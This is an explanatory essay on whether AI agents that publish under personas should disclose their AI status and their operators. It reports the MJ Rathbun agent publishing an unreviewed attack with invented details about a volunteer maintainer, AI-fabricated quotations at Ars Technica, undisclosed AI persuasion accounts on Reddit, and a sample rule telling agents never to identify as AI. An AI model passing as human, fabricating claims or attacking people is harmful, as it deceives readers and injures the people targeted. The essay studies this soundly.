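# Should AI agents that publish under a persona have to disclose that they are AI?

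## What is an AI agent with a persona, and what could it be required to disclose?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions by itself, such as writing, posting and replying, to pursue a goal someone gave it. Some agents now keep blogs, run social media accounts and answer the people who comment. They do this under a persona, which is the name, picture, biography and manner an account uses to publish. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that starts it and can stop it.

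A reader of a blog written by an AI agent may not know that the author is an AI, or who runs the agent and is responsible for what it publishes. Revealing the first is called AI disclosure, and revealing the second is called operator disclosure. An operator can make either disclosure without the other. For example, an operator can label an account as a bot but remain anonymous, or a company can put its name on a blog without saying that an agent writes all of it.

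### How an agent comes to run a blog

OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025, is a good example of how an AI agent works because all of its instructions are plain text files. *Case Study* (2026), by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes it as a personal assistant that people talk to through ordinary chat apps and extend with add-ons called skills. The program typically relies on an outside model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models. OpenClaw sends text to the model, and the model's replies determine what the program does next, such as fetching a page, saving a file or publishing a post.

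OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template* has a new agent set up its persona first. The agent asks its user for a name, proposes a one-line description of its manner, and picks an emoji. If an image generator is available, the agent then draws four portraits on one sheet and the user chooses a face. The set-up takes one short conversation.

OpenClaw stores an agent's character in a file called SOUL.md. The default text, in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The template also calls for opinions, including disagreement and amusement, and for a tone that is neither corporate nor flattering. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends filling the file with tone, humour and bluntness and keeping operating rules elsewhere. Those rules go into AGENTS.md, and other files hold the agent's name, facts about its user and its memories. The model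 itself retains nothing between sessions, so a blogger persona can refer back to last month's post only if a file records it.

The persona file is text that the program adds to the prompt. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), a security analysis of OpenClaw's code, found that the program does this at every call to the model, and it classes the file as a soft constraint. The model usually follows the file, but no separate software checks that it has. A hostile instruction hidden in a web page or a reader's comment can override it.

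The persona file has a large effect on how an agent writes. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum built for AI agents. Four of them differed from a default agent only in their persona file. The agent instructed to speak rarely and with certainty averaged 9 words per post or comment, the one with an explainer's persona averaged 261, and the default agent averaged 92. An agent with a contrarian persona used phrases of disagreement about three times as often per sentence as the default. When the model changed but the persona stayed the same, average length ranged only from 92 to 216 words. Each condition had a single agent, so the exact figures deserve little weight, and short posts are unsurprising from an agent instructed to be terse. Still, an operator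 can largely determine how a persona sounds by writing a page of plain English.

The agent may also come to write part of that page. The default persona file ends by inviting the agent to revise it and asking it to tell the user about any change. Wilson and colleagues barred the agent from editing the file to prevent that kind of drift.

The agent also needs a way to publish and a trigger to start it working. It can publish through skills and command-line tools. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* describes a trigger called a "heartbeat", which wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to check for anything that needs doing. OpenClaw's *Automations* adds jobs that run at fixed times or in response to an outside event, such as an incoming email. In the Moltbook experiment, the trigger was one sentence telling the agent to check the site and engage in keeping with its persona. Each agent received it about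 400 times in the week, or about once every 25 minutes.

### How much of the work a person does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. (An "operator" in that paper does most of the work and calls on the AI for help, which is close to the opposite of the word's meaning here.) On a blog, an operator could be a columnist who uses a model to tidy her grammar. As a collaborator, she and the model take turns drafting passages. As a consultant, she sends comments while the agent plans and writes. As an approver, she leaves all the work to the agent, but it needs her approval to publish. As an observer, she lets the agent choose its subjects and publish text that she has not read.

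The disclosure question concerns the most autonomous agents. Few people think a columnist must tell her readers that she used a grammar tool. Cases where a person acts only as an approver are harder. An owner who clicks "approve" on forty posts in two minutes has reviewed them in form only, and anyone writing a rule that exempts human-reviewed text has to decide whether that counts. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. The same model can polish one person's drafts and run another person's blog alone, so the model's name doesn't show how much a person did.

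OpenClaw's documentation covers both reviewed and unreviewed publishing. Under the default operating rules, an agent should ask before tweeting or posting publicly. *Standing orders*, a page on giving agents lasting authority, includes a sample programme for a brand's blog and social media in which the owner reviews every post for 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval. From day 31, blog posts may go out without the owner reading them, and readers would see no change on the page. The same sample includes the rule "Never identify as AI in public-facing content". The sample is meant to be adapted and isn't a default setting, and nobody knows how many operators have copied the rule.

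A rule telling an agent to ask for approval before posting is only text in a prompt. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" such instructions, and advises building the approval step into the surrounding system so that the agent cannot post without approval.

Operators may also not want their agents to consult them. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces an account by the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that in February 2026 published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The operator had told the agent to set up a website, blog often about its work and manage its own scheduled reminders. Day to day, the operator supervised it with replies of five to ten words, often telling it to answer people itself. According to this account, which outsiders cannot check, the operator did not read the post before it appeared.

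It is generally hard to tell whether a person prompted an agent's post. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison thought the post looked like something an OpenClaw agent might write unprompted, but added that an owner could easily prompt an agent to do the same while keeping full control. Timing gives a partial clue. An agent on a heartbeat posts at fairly even intervals, so *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) treats irregular posting as a sign that a person stepped in. But timing doesn't show how much that person contributed, which could be anything from one word to a finished argument.

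### Pen names, characters and AIs that pass as people

People have long published under pseudonyms, and the practice is mostly respectable. When Mary Ann Evans wrote as George Eliot, her readers were wrong about the author's name and sex but right that a human had written the novels. A fictional narrator such as Dr Watson differs from a pseudonym because readers know that the narrator isn't the author.

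An AI persona can be just as open, since an agent can have a distinct personality and still disclose that it is AI. The Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, introduces its agents on a public page called *OpenClaw AI Agents*. One of them, Doug, appears there as the AI assistant of someone called Andy, running on Claude Opus 4, with a sceptical temperament and views about identity.

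An AI passes as a person when readers take it for a human being and nobody corrects them. This can happen without any false statement, because a human name, a realistic portrait and a few first-person remarks are enough. Fiction can have the same effect. Readers of a blog narrated by the ghost of a Victorian mayor know that the mayor is made up, but may well assume that a human writes the blog.

Most AI agents appear to have no default of disclosing that they are AI. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used agents and found no documented default for disclosing AI status in 21 of them. Only three supported watermarks or similar marks in the media they generate. Staufer and colleagues conclude that most agents do not disclose by default, which is a little more than their evidence supports, because they read public documents and did not test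 how the agents behave. Their sample also consists of general-purpose products, many of them for office work, rather than blogging personas. But they found that platforms selling agents to businesses generally leave it to the customer to inform people, and OpenClaw's defaults have a similar effect. Neither its standard persona file nor its standard operating rules include an instruction to tell readers that they are reading an AI, so the operator decides whether to disclose this unless the model does so unprompted.

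### An invented example: Joan Pell

Suppose a town called Aldermere has 40,000 people, no surviving newspaper, and a blog called *The Public Gallery* that covers its council. The author is Joan Pell. Her portrait shows a grey-haired woman in reading glasses, and her biography reads: "Joan Pell watches Aldermere council so that you don't have to."

Joan Pell is an AI agent. At six each morning it checks the council's website for new agendas and minutes, picks a subject, writes about 600 words and publishes them. It then posts a summary and a link from Joan's social media account. Every half hour it reads new comments in both places and replies in character, drily and with some impatience with jargon. Its files contain nothing about whether to disclose that it is an AI.

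The operator is Martin Reeve, who owns a lettings business in the town. He read every post for the first month and has read almost none since. His firm has an application for twelve flats before the planning committee. He has never told the agent to support it, but in the persona file he asked for a writer who is dismissive of people who block new housing.

The blog is mostly accurate and quite popular, and several councillors read it. A resident asks in the comments whether Joan was in the room for Tuesday's vote.

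### What a duty could demand

Lawmakers or platforms could ask for several things here, and each would reach different people at a different moment.

| Form of disclosure | Who would see it | When | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the biography | Readers who open Joan's profile or "About" page | Whenever they look, which may be never | That Joan is an AI |
| Account badge | Anyone who sees the account's name on the social media platform | Each time a post or reply appears there | That the account is automated |
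| Label on each post | Everyone who opens the post, including from a search engine | While reading | That an AI wrote this text |
| Truthful answer when asked | The person who asks, and later readers of the thread | After someone has become suspicious | That the party replying is an AI |
| Machine-readable mark | Platforms, search engines and browsers with the right software | When the software scans the text; readers only if it then shows a notice | That the content came from an AI |
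| Operator's name | All readers if the blog prints it; otherwise whoever holds the record | While reading, or after a complaint | That Martin Reeve answers for the blog |

A label on each post is the surest way to reach a casual reader of the blog, but it is lost as soon as someone pastes two paragraphs into a neighbourhood chat group. A badge appears on Joan's replies across the social media platform but has no equivalent on a website that Reeve runs himself. The duty to answer truthfully is the easiest for the operator to meet. It would get the resident in the comments an honest reply if they asked whether Joan is an AI. But the resident asked whether Joan was in the room, and a bare "no" would be true and still leave them thinking she is a person.

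Each form of disclosure also requires work from a different party. Reeve can quickly write a biography, but only the platform can create a badge, and a machine-readable mark generally depends on whoever built the model or the software around it. European Union law similarly divides duties between a "provider" and a "deployer".

Reeve could disclose that he is the operator by printing his name on the blog, or by giving it only to the web host or a public register, which would release it to someone with a legal claim. The second option would let that person sue him, but ordinary readers would not learn about his planning application. Good security practice doesn't give readers this information either, and may make it harder to find. IMDA advises operators to give an agent its own accounts and credentials and to keep logs that make its actions attributable. The separate accounts keep the operator's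 name out of public view, and the logs stay with the operator.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) treats the existence of an agent and "for whom it works" as separate facts that a developer might hide, and uses the example of a restaurant to show why both matter. The restaurant may want to keep bots away but still accept a booking from an agent that represents a real customer. If it knows only that the caller is an AI, it cannot tell whether the caller represents a customer. Aldermere's readers are in a similar position. Learning that Joan is an AI gives them a reason to check whether a councillor really said what the blog quotes, but they would need to know about Reeve to suspect the blog's enthusiasm for new flats.

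## What has happened when AI agents published under a persona?

The best-documented case is the attack that MJ Rathbun, the OpenClaw agent, published in February 2026. Its target was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. He described the events as they unfolded in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The case suggests that labeling an agent as AI may not be enough, because Shambaugh knew from the start that he was dealing with an AI but didn't know whose it was.

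### A declared agent with an unknown operator

On 10 February the agent proposed a small change to matplotlib's code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. The proposal, posted from the agent's account (crabby-rathbun, 2026), would replace one function with another in selected places to make the library run faster. Matplotlib's maintainers had reserved the task for beginners. Shambaugh later explained that he had spent longer writing up the task and measuring the speed gain than he would have spent making the change himself, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The project also required that a person who understood the new code take part in submitting it.

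Shambaugh closed the request with a comment, reproduced by the blogger DeepakNess, that begins "Per your website you are an OpenClaw AI agent". About half an hour later, the agent replied with a link to a post on its blog titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent accused him of hypocrisy, because he had made similar speed improvements himself, and attributed his decision to insecurity and prejudice. It had searched the web for personal information about him, and it presented some invented details as fact. The agent soon published an apology, but it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

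Someone who saw only the agent's profile could have taken it for a person, but someone who read the whole attack could hardly have done so, unless they suspected a hoax. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as working under a constructed human identity while nobody could identify its operator. The name was human, and a commenter on The Shamblog traced the profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who died in 1943 and specialised in crustaceans (OpenClaw's emblem is a lobster). The greeting on the agent's blog introduced "a scientific coding specialist". But Shambaugh had learned from the same website that the account was an agent, and in the attack the agent complained that matplotlib was turning away AI agents.

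The disclosure allowed Shambaugh to apply the project's policy. That also gives the next operator a reason to hide that their agent is an AI. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that because he knew the author was an AI agent, he understood that the rant did not come from an obsessive human who might want to hurt him physically.

But Shambaugh still had nobody to complain to. He publicly asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if necessary, and for days nobody did. Asking the agent didn't help either. It wrote in one comment that "MJ" had deployed it and told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but MJ was the agent's own name, and Shambaugh thought the comment too confused to rely on.

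The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. A statement appeared on the agent's blog, which is good evidence that its author controlled the agent but doesn't establish who they are. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. When the agent reported that people were angry about its post, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. He asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

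So the public never got useful operator disclosure. They learned only that an operator existed and what that person claimed to have done. Shambaugh was able to ask for the agent to be stopped only because the operator chose to give him a way to do so.

### How readers took the attack

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw around the internet sided with the agent. This is his impression and not a count, but he noticed a pattern in it: people tended to take the agent's side when someone had linked them straight to its blog, and less often when they had read his account or the full GitHub discussion. Some argued that a project should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. (The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, so they would have turned it down anyway.)

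These readers could mostly see the AI disclosure in the text of the attack, but they didn't have the other side of the story. A label would not have explained why matplotlib kept easy tasks for beginners.

The comments under Shambaugh's posts also include reactions to an agent that disclosed it was AI. The commenter signed as Ember, an OpenClaw agent, and said "my human" had posted the text. Ember argued that the attack persuaded people because such claims could now be produced automatically, while checking them still took human time. One reader answered that nobody was reading AI-generated slop, and another replied that he had read it and it was worth reading. Readers could see that Ember was an AI and decide whether to read its comment, though its operator was identified only by a username.

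In the comments on The Shamblog's fourth post, readers accused a commenter who was promoting his own software of being a bot. According to a reply under the same name, AI had generated the comment but the commenter was human. Both claims could be true, and readers could not have known from a bare "AI" label whether it meant that AI had generated the comment or that the commenter was an AI.

### Did the agent act alone?

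Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator directing or approving it. He put the chance that the operator ordered or approved it at 20%, and the chance that a person was pretending to be an agent at 5%.

Shambaugh's main evidence is the agent's record on GitHub. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the attack eight hours in. It also produced posts of around a thousand words back to back, faster than a person could have researched and written them. The operator's statement, by contrast, rambles and has spelling mistakes. This makes it very likely that software wrote the posts. It is weaker evidence about who had the idea for the attack, since an operator could have sent a one-line order during the run without leaving a trace on GitHub. Shambaugh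 concedes that there are no logs from anywhere else and that the operator's story may be invented. The operator even wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but probably left out a "not", since those words come between two denials.

Reporters could not determine how far a human was behind the account. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes unanswered messages to Shambaugh and to an address that seemed to belong to the agent, and concludes that the account might have been a human posing as AI. Gizmodo's *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* points to an earlier entry on the agent's blog, a template with blanks for the day's topic and its "key insight". Gizmodo infers that someone had directed the agent to produce excitable posts, and so blames a careless person.

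The operator later confirmed part of this, having told the agent to blog often. But a template for describing what one has learned is very different from an order to attack a volunteer. Gizmodo's view is also closer to Shambaugh's than its headline suggests. He too thinks the operator was most likely careless, writing some combative lines into the persona file, letting the agent add others, and only loosely monitoring the result. They disagree about how alarming that is. On either view, a person could have stopped the agent, and readers could not find out who that person was.

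### The invented quotations at Ars Technica

On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article on the affair that also contained AI-generated falsehoods. *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, by Edwards and Orland, quoted several sentences from Shambaugh's blog that do not appear there, including a warning that the line between "human intent and machine output" would become harder to trace. Shambaugh had not spoken to the site, and he said publicly that he had never written the words.

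Ars Technica took the article down, almost certainly on the Friday it was published. 404 Media gives that date, and a reader of The Shamblog copied out a staff member's forum message that announced the removal and mentioned that it was Friday afternoon. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal to two days after publication. On the Sunday, Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) stated that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations and called this a serious failure of the site's standards. The editor, Ken Fisher, apologised to readers and to Shambaugh.

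Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible, gave his account the same day. According to Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he said he was working in bed with a fever when he tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract exact quotations from sources. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. He said that he and his co-author had written the article themselves. Ars Technica fired him, and in April it published *Our newsroom AI policy* (2026), which explains to readers how it uses generative AI.

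The site issued its correction quickly, but some people took the removal of the original text to mean that the story about the agent was false. Shambaugh therefore asked the site to restore the text and state exactly why it had retracted it.

Ars Technica already had a rule that allowed AI-generated material only for demonstration and with a clear label. The rule didn't help, because Edwards did not realise that ChatGPT had written the sentences and so did not know to label them. It did help that readers knew whom to hold responsible, since the article named two writers, who answered to an editor. Shambaugh contrasted the site, which could lose its readers' trust and had to work to win it back, with the agent that attacked him, which had no reputation to protect.

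### Undeclared commenters on Reddit

A year earlier, researchers at the University of Zurich had run an experiment that also hid its use of AI. It took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Users award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. Over about four months ending in early 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users.

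Some comments responded only to the post. For others, a second model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, to tailor the argument to them. Several comments claimed a personal history to support the argument. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

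The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reported that the AI comments won deltas at three to six times the human rate. This is weaker evidence of AI's skill at persuasion than it seems, because the accounts could invent whatever life story suited the argument, while honest human commenters have to argue from their own lives.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers and told members about it in April 2025. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers had not asked the moderators for permission. The researchers replied that telling people would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment by hand for harmful content. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

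Before the study, the university's ethics committee advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Afterwards, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher. It at first declined the moderators' request to block publication, saying that the findings were important and the risks small. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said its committee would review such studies more strictly.

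People on the forum didn't know that an AI was replying to them or that a university was running it. Disclosure could have made both facts clear. If the researchers did check every comment by hand, a disclosure rule that exempted human-reviewed text would not have applied to any of the comments.

### People behind the agents on Moltbook

On Moltbook, the forum built for AI agents, people doubted instead whether the accounts were really AI. Every account was supposed to be an agent, and visitors came to see what agents would do when people left them alone. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said that his own agent had built the whole site and that no human had written any of the code.

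*The Moltbook Illusion* used the timing of posts to look for human involvement, and other evidence also suggests that people were involved. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports a finding by the security firm Wiz that only about 17,000 people owned the agents, or one person for every 88 agents, which implies roughly 1.5 million registered agents. Many may have been little more than registered names, since the site didn't limit registrations and one researcher showed that a single agent could create hundreds of thousands of accounts. The site's design also let people post in an agent's name. Some of the posts that made headlines as signs of machine consciousness came from people's marketing accounts or had never appeared on Moltbook.

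The available evidence doesn't establish how much of the activity people directed. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots accounted for 54% of it. He adds that it isn't clear whether this means people writing the posts themselves or telling their agents what to write. The distinction matters because an owner who tells an agent to post about religion has influenced the post, but an AI has still written it. Wiz's ratio doesn't settle the question either, because one person can own 88 agents and never tell any of them what to say. The Moltbook experiment by Wilson and colleagues shows that agents can keep posting for a week when given the same general one-sentence prompt repeatedly, so human control of the whole site is as implausible as full autonomy.

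An AI label would have been useless here. The site itself already served as one, and for some posts it was false.

### Journalists who did not exist

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind an Iranian influence campaign. According to the news site The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the campaign used seven fake journalist identities. About a dozen outlets published or reprinted close to 100 articles under those names. The campaign also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little notice.

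People ran this campaign using ChatGPT along with older methods, so it is not a case of an agent acting on its own. But it shows how a persona can add credibility. The comments came from accounts that nobody had a reason to trust, while the articles had a journalist's byline and the standing of the outlets that ran them. "Written with AI" at the foot of an article might have made an editor hesitate, but it would not have revealed that the journalist was invented or who had invented them.

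### Would a label have changed the outcome?

The table supposes that each operator had complied with a duty to disclose.

| Case | People misled | What they got wrong | Effect of an AI label | Effect of naming the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Some readers of the attack | Shambaugh's motives and conduct | Very little, since the attack presented its author as an AI | Shambaugh could have demanded a correction at once |
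| r/changemyview | Users who had asked for arguments | That the commenters were people with the histories they claimed | Large: moderators would have removed the comments | Users would have known they were in an experiment |
| Moltbook | Visitors and some journalists | How far agents acted without people | None | Visitors could have seen how many accounts one person ran |
| Iranian campaign | Editors and readers | That the journalists existed and were independent | Some extra caution | Outlets would probably have refused the articles |

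An AI label would have made the most difference on Reddit, where people thought the writer had lived through what the posts described. In the other cases, knowing who was responsible for the text would have been more useful than a label.

However, operators may not comply with a duty to disclose. The Zurich team knowingly broke the forum's rule, and a covert influence campaign won't name its sponsor on an article. Rathbun's operator voluntarily disclosed the AI but gave no name, even after the affair had become news. A duty to disclose is more likely to work on operators who have never thought about the question or who would rather not break a rule. Martin Reeve, with his council blog in Aldermere, may well be one of them.

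Such operators are missing from the table because they rarely make the news. These four cases came to light through a public quarrel, the researchers' own admission, a security failure and an investigation by the company whose model the campaign used. An undeclared agent that writes a mostly accurate blog and offends nobody would have led to none of these. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common undeclared agents are or how much harm the typical one does.

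## Why might readers be owed the knowledge that an author is an AI?

European Union rules on AI disclosure took effect on 2 August 2026. In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission explains that the rules are meant to let people know when they are dealing with an AI, or with something an AI made, so they can make informed decisions. It expects this to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, fraud and "manipulation at scale", and to protect democracy and public trust.

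These aims rest on several arguments, which don't all support the same duty. The worry about deception applies even to one blog with one reader, while manipulation at scale is mainly a concern with people who run many accounts. Philosophers add an argument about what it means to take someone's word for something. The Commission's list also leaves out the argument that a person harmed by a post needs somebody to complain to.

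### Deception

The simplest argument runs as follows.

1. A human name, portrait and biography lead readers to believe that a person wrote the text.
2. The belief is false, and readers act on it.
3. Anyone who causes a false belief that others act on, and could easily correct it, ought to correct it.
4. So an operator who gives an agent a human persona ought to tell readers that it is an AI.

In *Turing's Red Flag*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2015) proposed a law requiring designers to make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else. Each system would also have to identify itself at the start of any interaction, even with another AI. The name comes from a British law of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Walsh concedes that the old law restricted vehicles more than safety required, and that the railways profited from it.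 But he defends the idea behind it, that the public has a right to be warned about a new technology until people have adjusted to it.

Walsh feared that an AI could impersonate someone people trust, that people would overestimate what it can do, and that they might grow attached to it. He was less sure about written text. The Associated Press already used a program to produce most of its reports on US company earnings, and Walsh thought a narrow reading of his law would exempt such programs because they typically don't act autonomously or interact with anyone. He still wanted to know whether a human wrote what he was reading, because that would affect how emotionally engaged he was. He called this a grey area, in which readers might want a label on a football report but not on a table of share prices.

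The exemption would not cover Joan Pell, the invented council blogger in Aldermere. Joan picks its own subjects and answers comments, so it is both autonomous and interactive.

The argument's first premise depends on what readers assume when nobody tells them whether an author is an AI. Walsh thought society might repeal his law once AI systems became normal. If everyone assumed that local blogs were AI-written unless told otherwise, Joan's grey hair and reading glasses would mislead people no more than a cartoon mascot does. The Reddit users who unknowingly debated the University of Zurich's AI accounts in early 2025 had not come to assume by default that accounts were AI-run.

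The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more worried about the damage to trust in general. In a 2023 Atlantic essay, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he compares AIs that pass as people to counterfeit money and calls for a ban on making them or passing them along. Forged banknotes harm even people who never receive one, because everybody has to start checking their money. Dennett thought that "counterfeit people" would do enormous damage to human trust even if we learned to expose them. He wanted a watermark like the pattern that protects most banknotes, with "horrific penalties" for disabling it. In a 2023 interview, Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, he predicted that fake people would end up "destroying testimony and evidence". On this view, Joan also harms the next retired woman who starts a blog about the council, because readers who have found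 out about Joan may not believe that the new blogger exists.

Some readers accused Dennett of contradicting himself by calling AIs counterfeit people, because he had long held that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them is a good way to predict what it does. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* rejects this charge, since having beliefs is not enough to make something a person. It raises a more damaging objection of its own, which is that AI can threaten people's freedom in many ways, and it doubts that the threat comes mainly from AI that resembles a person. A labelled agent can still play on readers' fears, so a label would correct the false belief that the author is human but leave much of the manipulation in place.

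The same post discusses a distinction that Tim Worstall, a commenter on another blog, drew between two kinds of counterfeit coin. Some contained too little precious metal, so the people who accepted them lost money. Others were counterfeit only because someone other than the sovereign had minted them, which hurt the sovereign but not necessarily the holder. An accurate report by Joan is like the second kind. A reader who wants to know how the councillors voted finds out, and her false belief about Joan doesn't harm her.

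This is a good objection, but it doesn't cover everything on the blog. The resident who asked whether Joan was in the room for the vote was relying on her being a person. Martin Reeve, the operator, cannot know which readers will do that, but he could tell them all in one line that Joan is an AI.

### Does a pen name deceive in the same way?

If Reeve must not let readers think that Joan is a woman, perhaps Mary Ann Evans should not have let readers think that George Eliot was a man. Paterson (2020), in *Sincerely, Anonymous*, distinguishes pen names that readers can recognise as pen names from those they can't. Edward Gorey used anagrams of his own name, such as "Ogdred Weary", and a reader who notices that an author is hiding can choose to be more sceptical. "George Eliot" sounds like an ordinary name, so readers didn't know that the author was hiding. Paterson treats impersonation as a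 separate case, in which the speaker wants the audience to believe, wrongly, that they know who is speaking.

So a pen name can deceive, and "Joan Pell" does, as "George Eliot" did. But Eliot's readers were wrong only about her name and sex. Joan's readers may also wrongly believe that the author has lived among people like her characters, can be hurt by a bad review, and can write only a limited number of novels, all of which were true of Eliot.

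A human author can mislead readers just as badly, though. One of the Zurich accounts posed as a trauma counsellor. If a researcher had typed those comments by hand, Reddit users would have been equally wrong about the writer's experience. The deception argument therefore applies to invented experience whether a human or an AI writes it, and a duty limited to AI disclosure would cover only some cases.

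### Testimony

Philosophers call it "testimony" when people believe something because somebody told them. Most people in Aldermere who know anything about the council know it through testimony.

1. A reader who takes an author's word relies on someone who was in a position to know, who has to answer for mistakes and who has a reputation to lose.
2. An AI agent meets none of these conditions by itself.
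3. A reader who thinks the agent is a person therefore trusts its posts for reasons that don't apply.
4. So readers need to know that the author is an AI before they take its word.

Goldberg (2013), in *Anonymous Assertions*, defends something close to the first premise. When people assert something, they convey that they have the authority to say it, much as if they had promised it. A listener may ask "How do you know?", and it would be very odd for the speaker to ignore the question. Goldberg argues that anonymity weakens this promise by making it hard to enforce, and that speakers and listeners, knowing this, expect less of each other. A hidden AI persona removes the enforcement without readers' knowledge, so they still expect from Joan what they would expect from a columnist who signs her own name.

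Several philosophers defend the second premise, at least the part about answering for mistakes. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machines cannot testify because they cannot bear responsibility. They draw on Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it. They compare AI output to the squawks of a parrot trained to say "That is red!" at red things. You can learn from a reliable parrot that something red is nearby, as you could from a light sensor, but the parrot hasn't taken responsibility for the claim.

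In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) reach a similar conclusion by requiring that the people who deal with a speaker be able to sanction it. They think chatbots fail this test because a chatbot has no interests, so losing credibility isn't bad for it (quoted in Löhr, *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*). The question isn't settled; *Chatting with Bots*, for example, proposes an intermediate category called "proto-assertion".

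A reader might reply that she doesn't care whether Joan can testify as long as the facts are right. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) gives this reply some support. Mallory treats a chatbot's output as a prop in a game of make-believe, but holds that people can still gain knowledge from it through "quasi-testimony", which he connects to how we learn from scientific instruments. We are right to rely on a thermometer even though it has no reputation.

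I think this defeats the claim that AI text is worthless as evidence unless someone vouches for it, but that there is still a case for disclosure. People who read a thermometer know what it is and roughly how it goes wrong. Language models have typical faults of their own. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that models will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than they preserve exact wording, sources and who said what. The fabricated quotations at Ars Technica fit that prediction. A reader who knows that Joan is an AI has a reason to check its quotations first.

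Whether the argument also requires disclosing the operator depends partly on an older dispute about when listeners may trust a speaker. Reductionists about testimony say listeners need independent grounds for trust, while antireductionists say they may trust by default unless they have a reason for doubt. Matheson (2004) argues that reductionism places demands on speakers to identify themselves that antireductionism does not. Disclosing that an author is an AI is easier to defend on either view, because if an AI cannot testify, it isn't clear that default trust in speakers extends to it.

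### What an operator can supply

Sparrow and Flenady allow that a machine's output can justify a belief once a human vouches for it. That person needs a way to tell whether the machine works properly, and a standing that other people recognise. They don't need to understand its inner workings, since it may be enough to have watched it perform reliably over time.

Reeve read every post for a month, so he might reasonably vouch for Joan's summaries of the minutes, at least until something about the agent changes. He can't vouch for the replies it writes every half hour, because he doesn't read them. If he put his name on the blog, readers would also have someone to hold to account, and he would have a reputation at stake because he has a business in the town. Joan can build a reputation too, but if Joan were discredited, Reeve could switch to a new persona the next morning.

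Nobody from *The Public Gallery* was in the room on Tuesday, and the man who runs the blog can't supply that experience by signing the post. When the blog presents something as first-hand, readers need to be told that an AI wrote it, even if they know exactly who runs the blog.

Löhr doubts that a human can be responsible for everything a chatbot says. He imagines a future home assistant that keeps learning from its owner after the sale. If it wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, it makes little sense to blame the manufacturer, which didn't choose that sentence and couldn't have predicted it. He concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to such machines or accept that we have no words for what they do.

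Reeve has a weaker excuse than that manufacturer. He wrote the agent's instructions and decided to stop reading the posts. He may not have foreseen a particular mistake, but he knew that mistakes would be published without him reading them first.

### Numbers

So far the arguments have concerned one agent and its readers. The argument from numbers concerns an operator who runs many.

1. Readers treat the number of people who hold a view as evidence of how popular it is and, often, of whether it is true.
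2. As evidence of truth, the number is worth much less if those people did not make up their minds separately.
3. One operator can run many agents that look like separate people.
4. So readers need to know which accounts do not belong to separate people.

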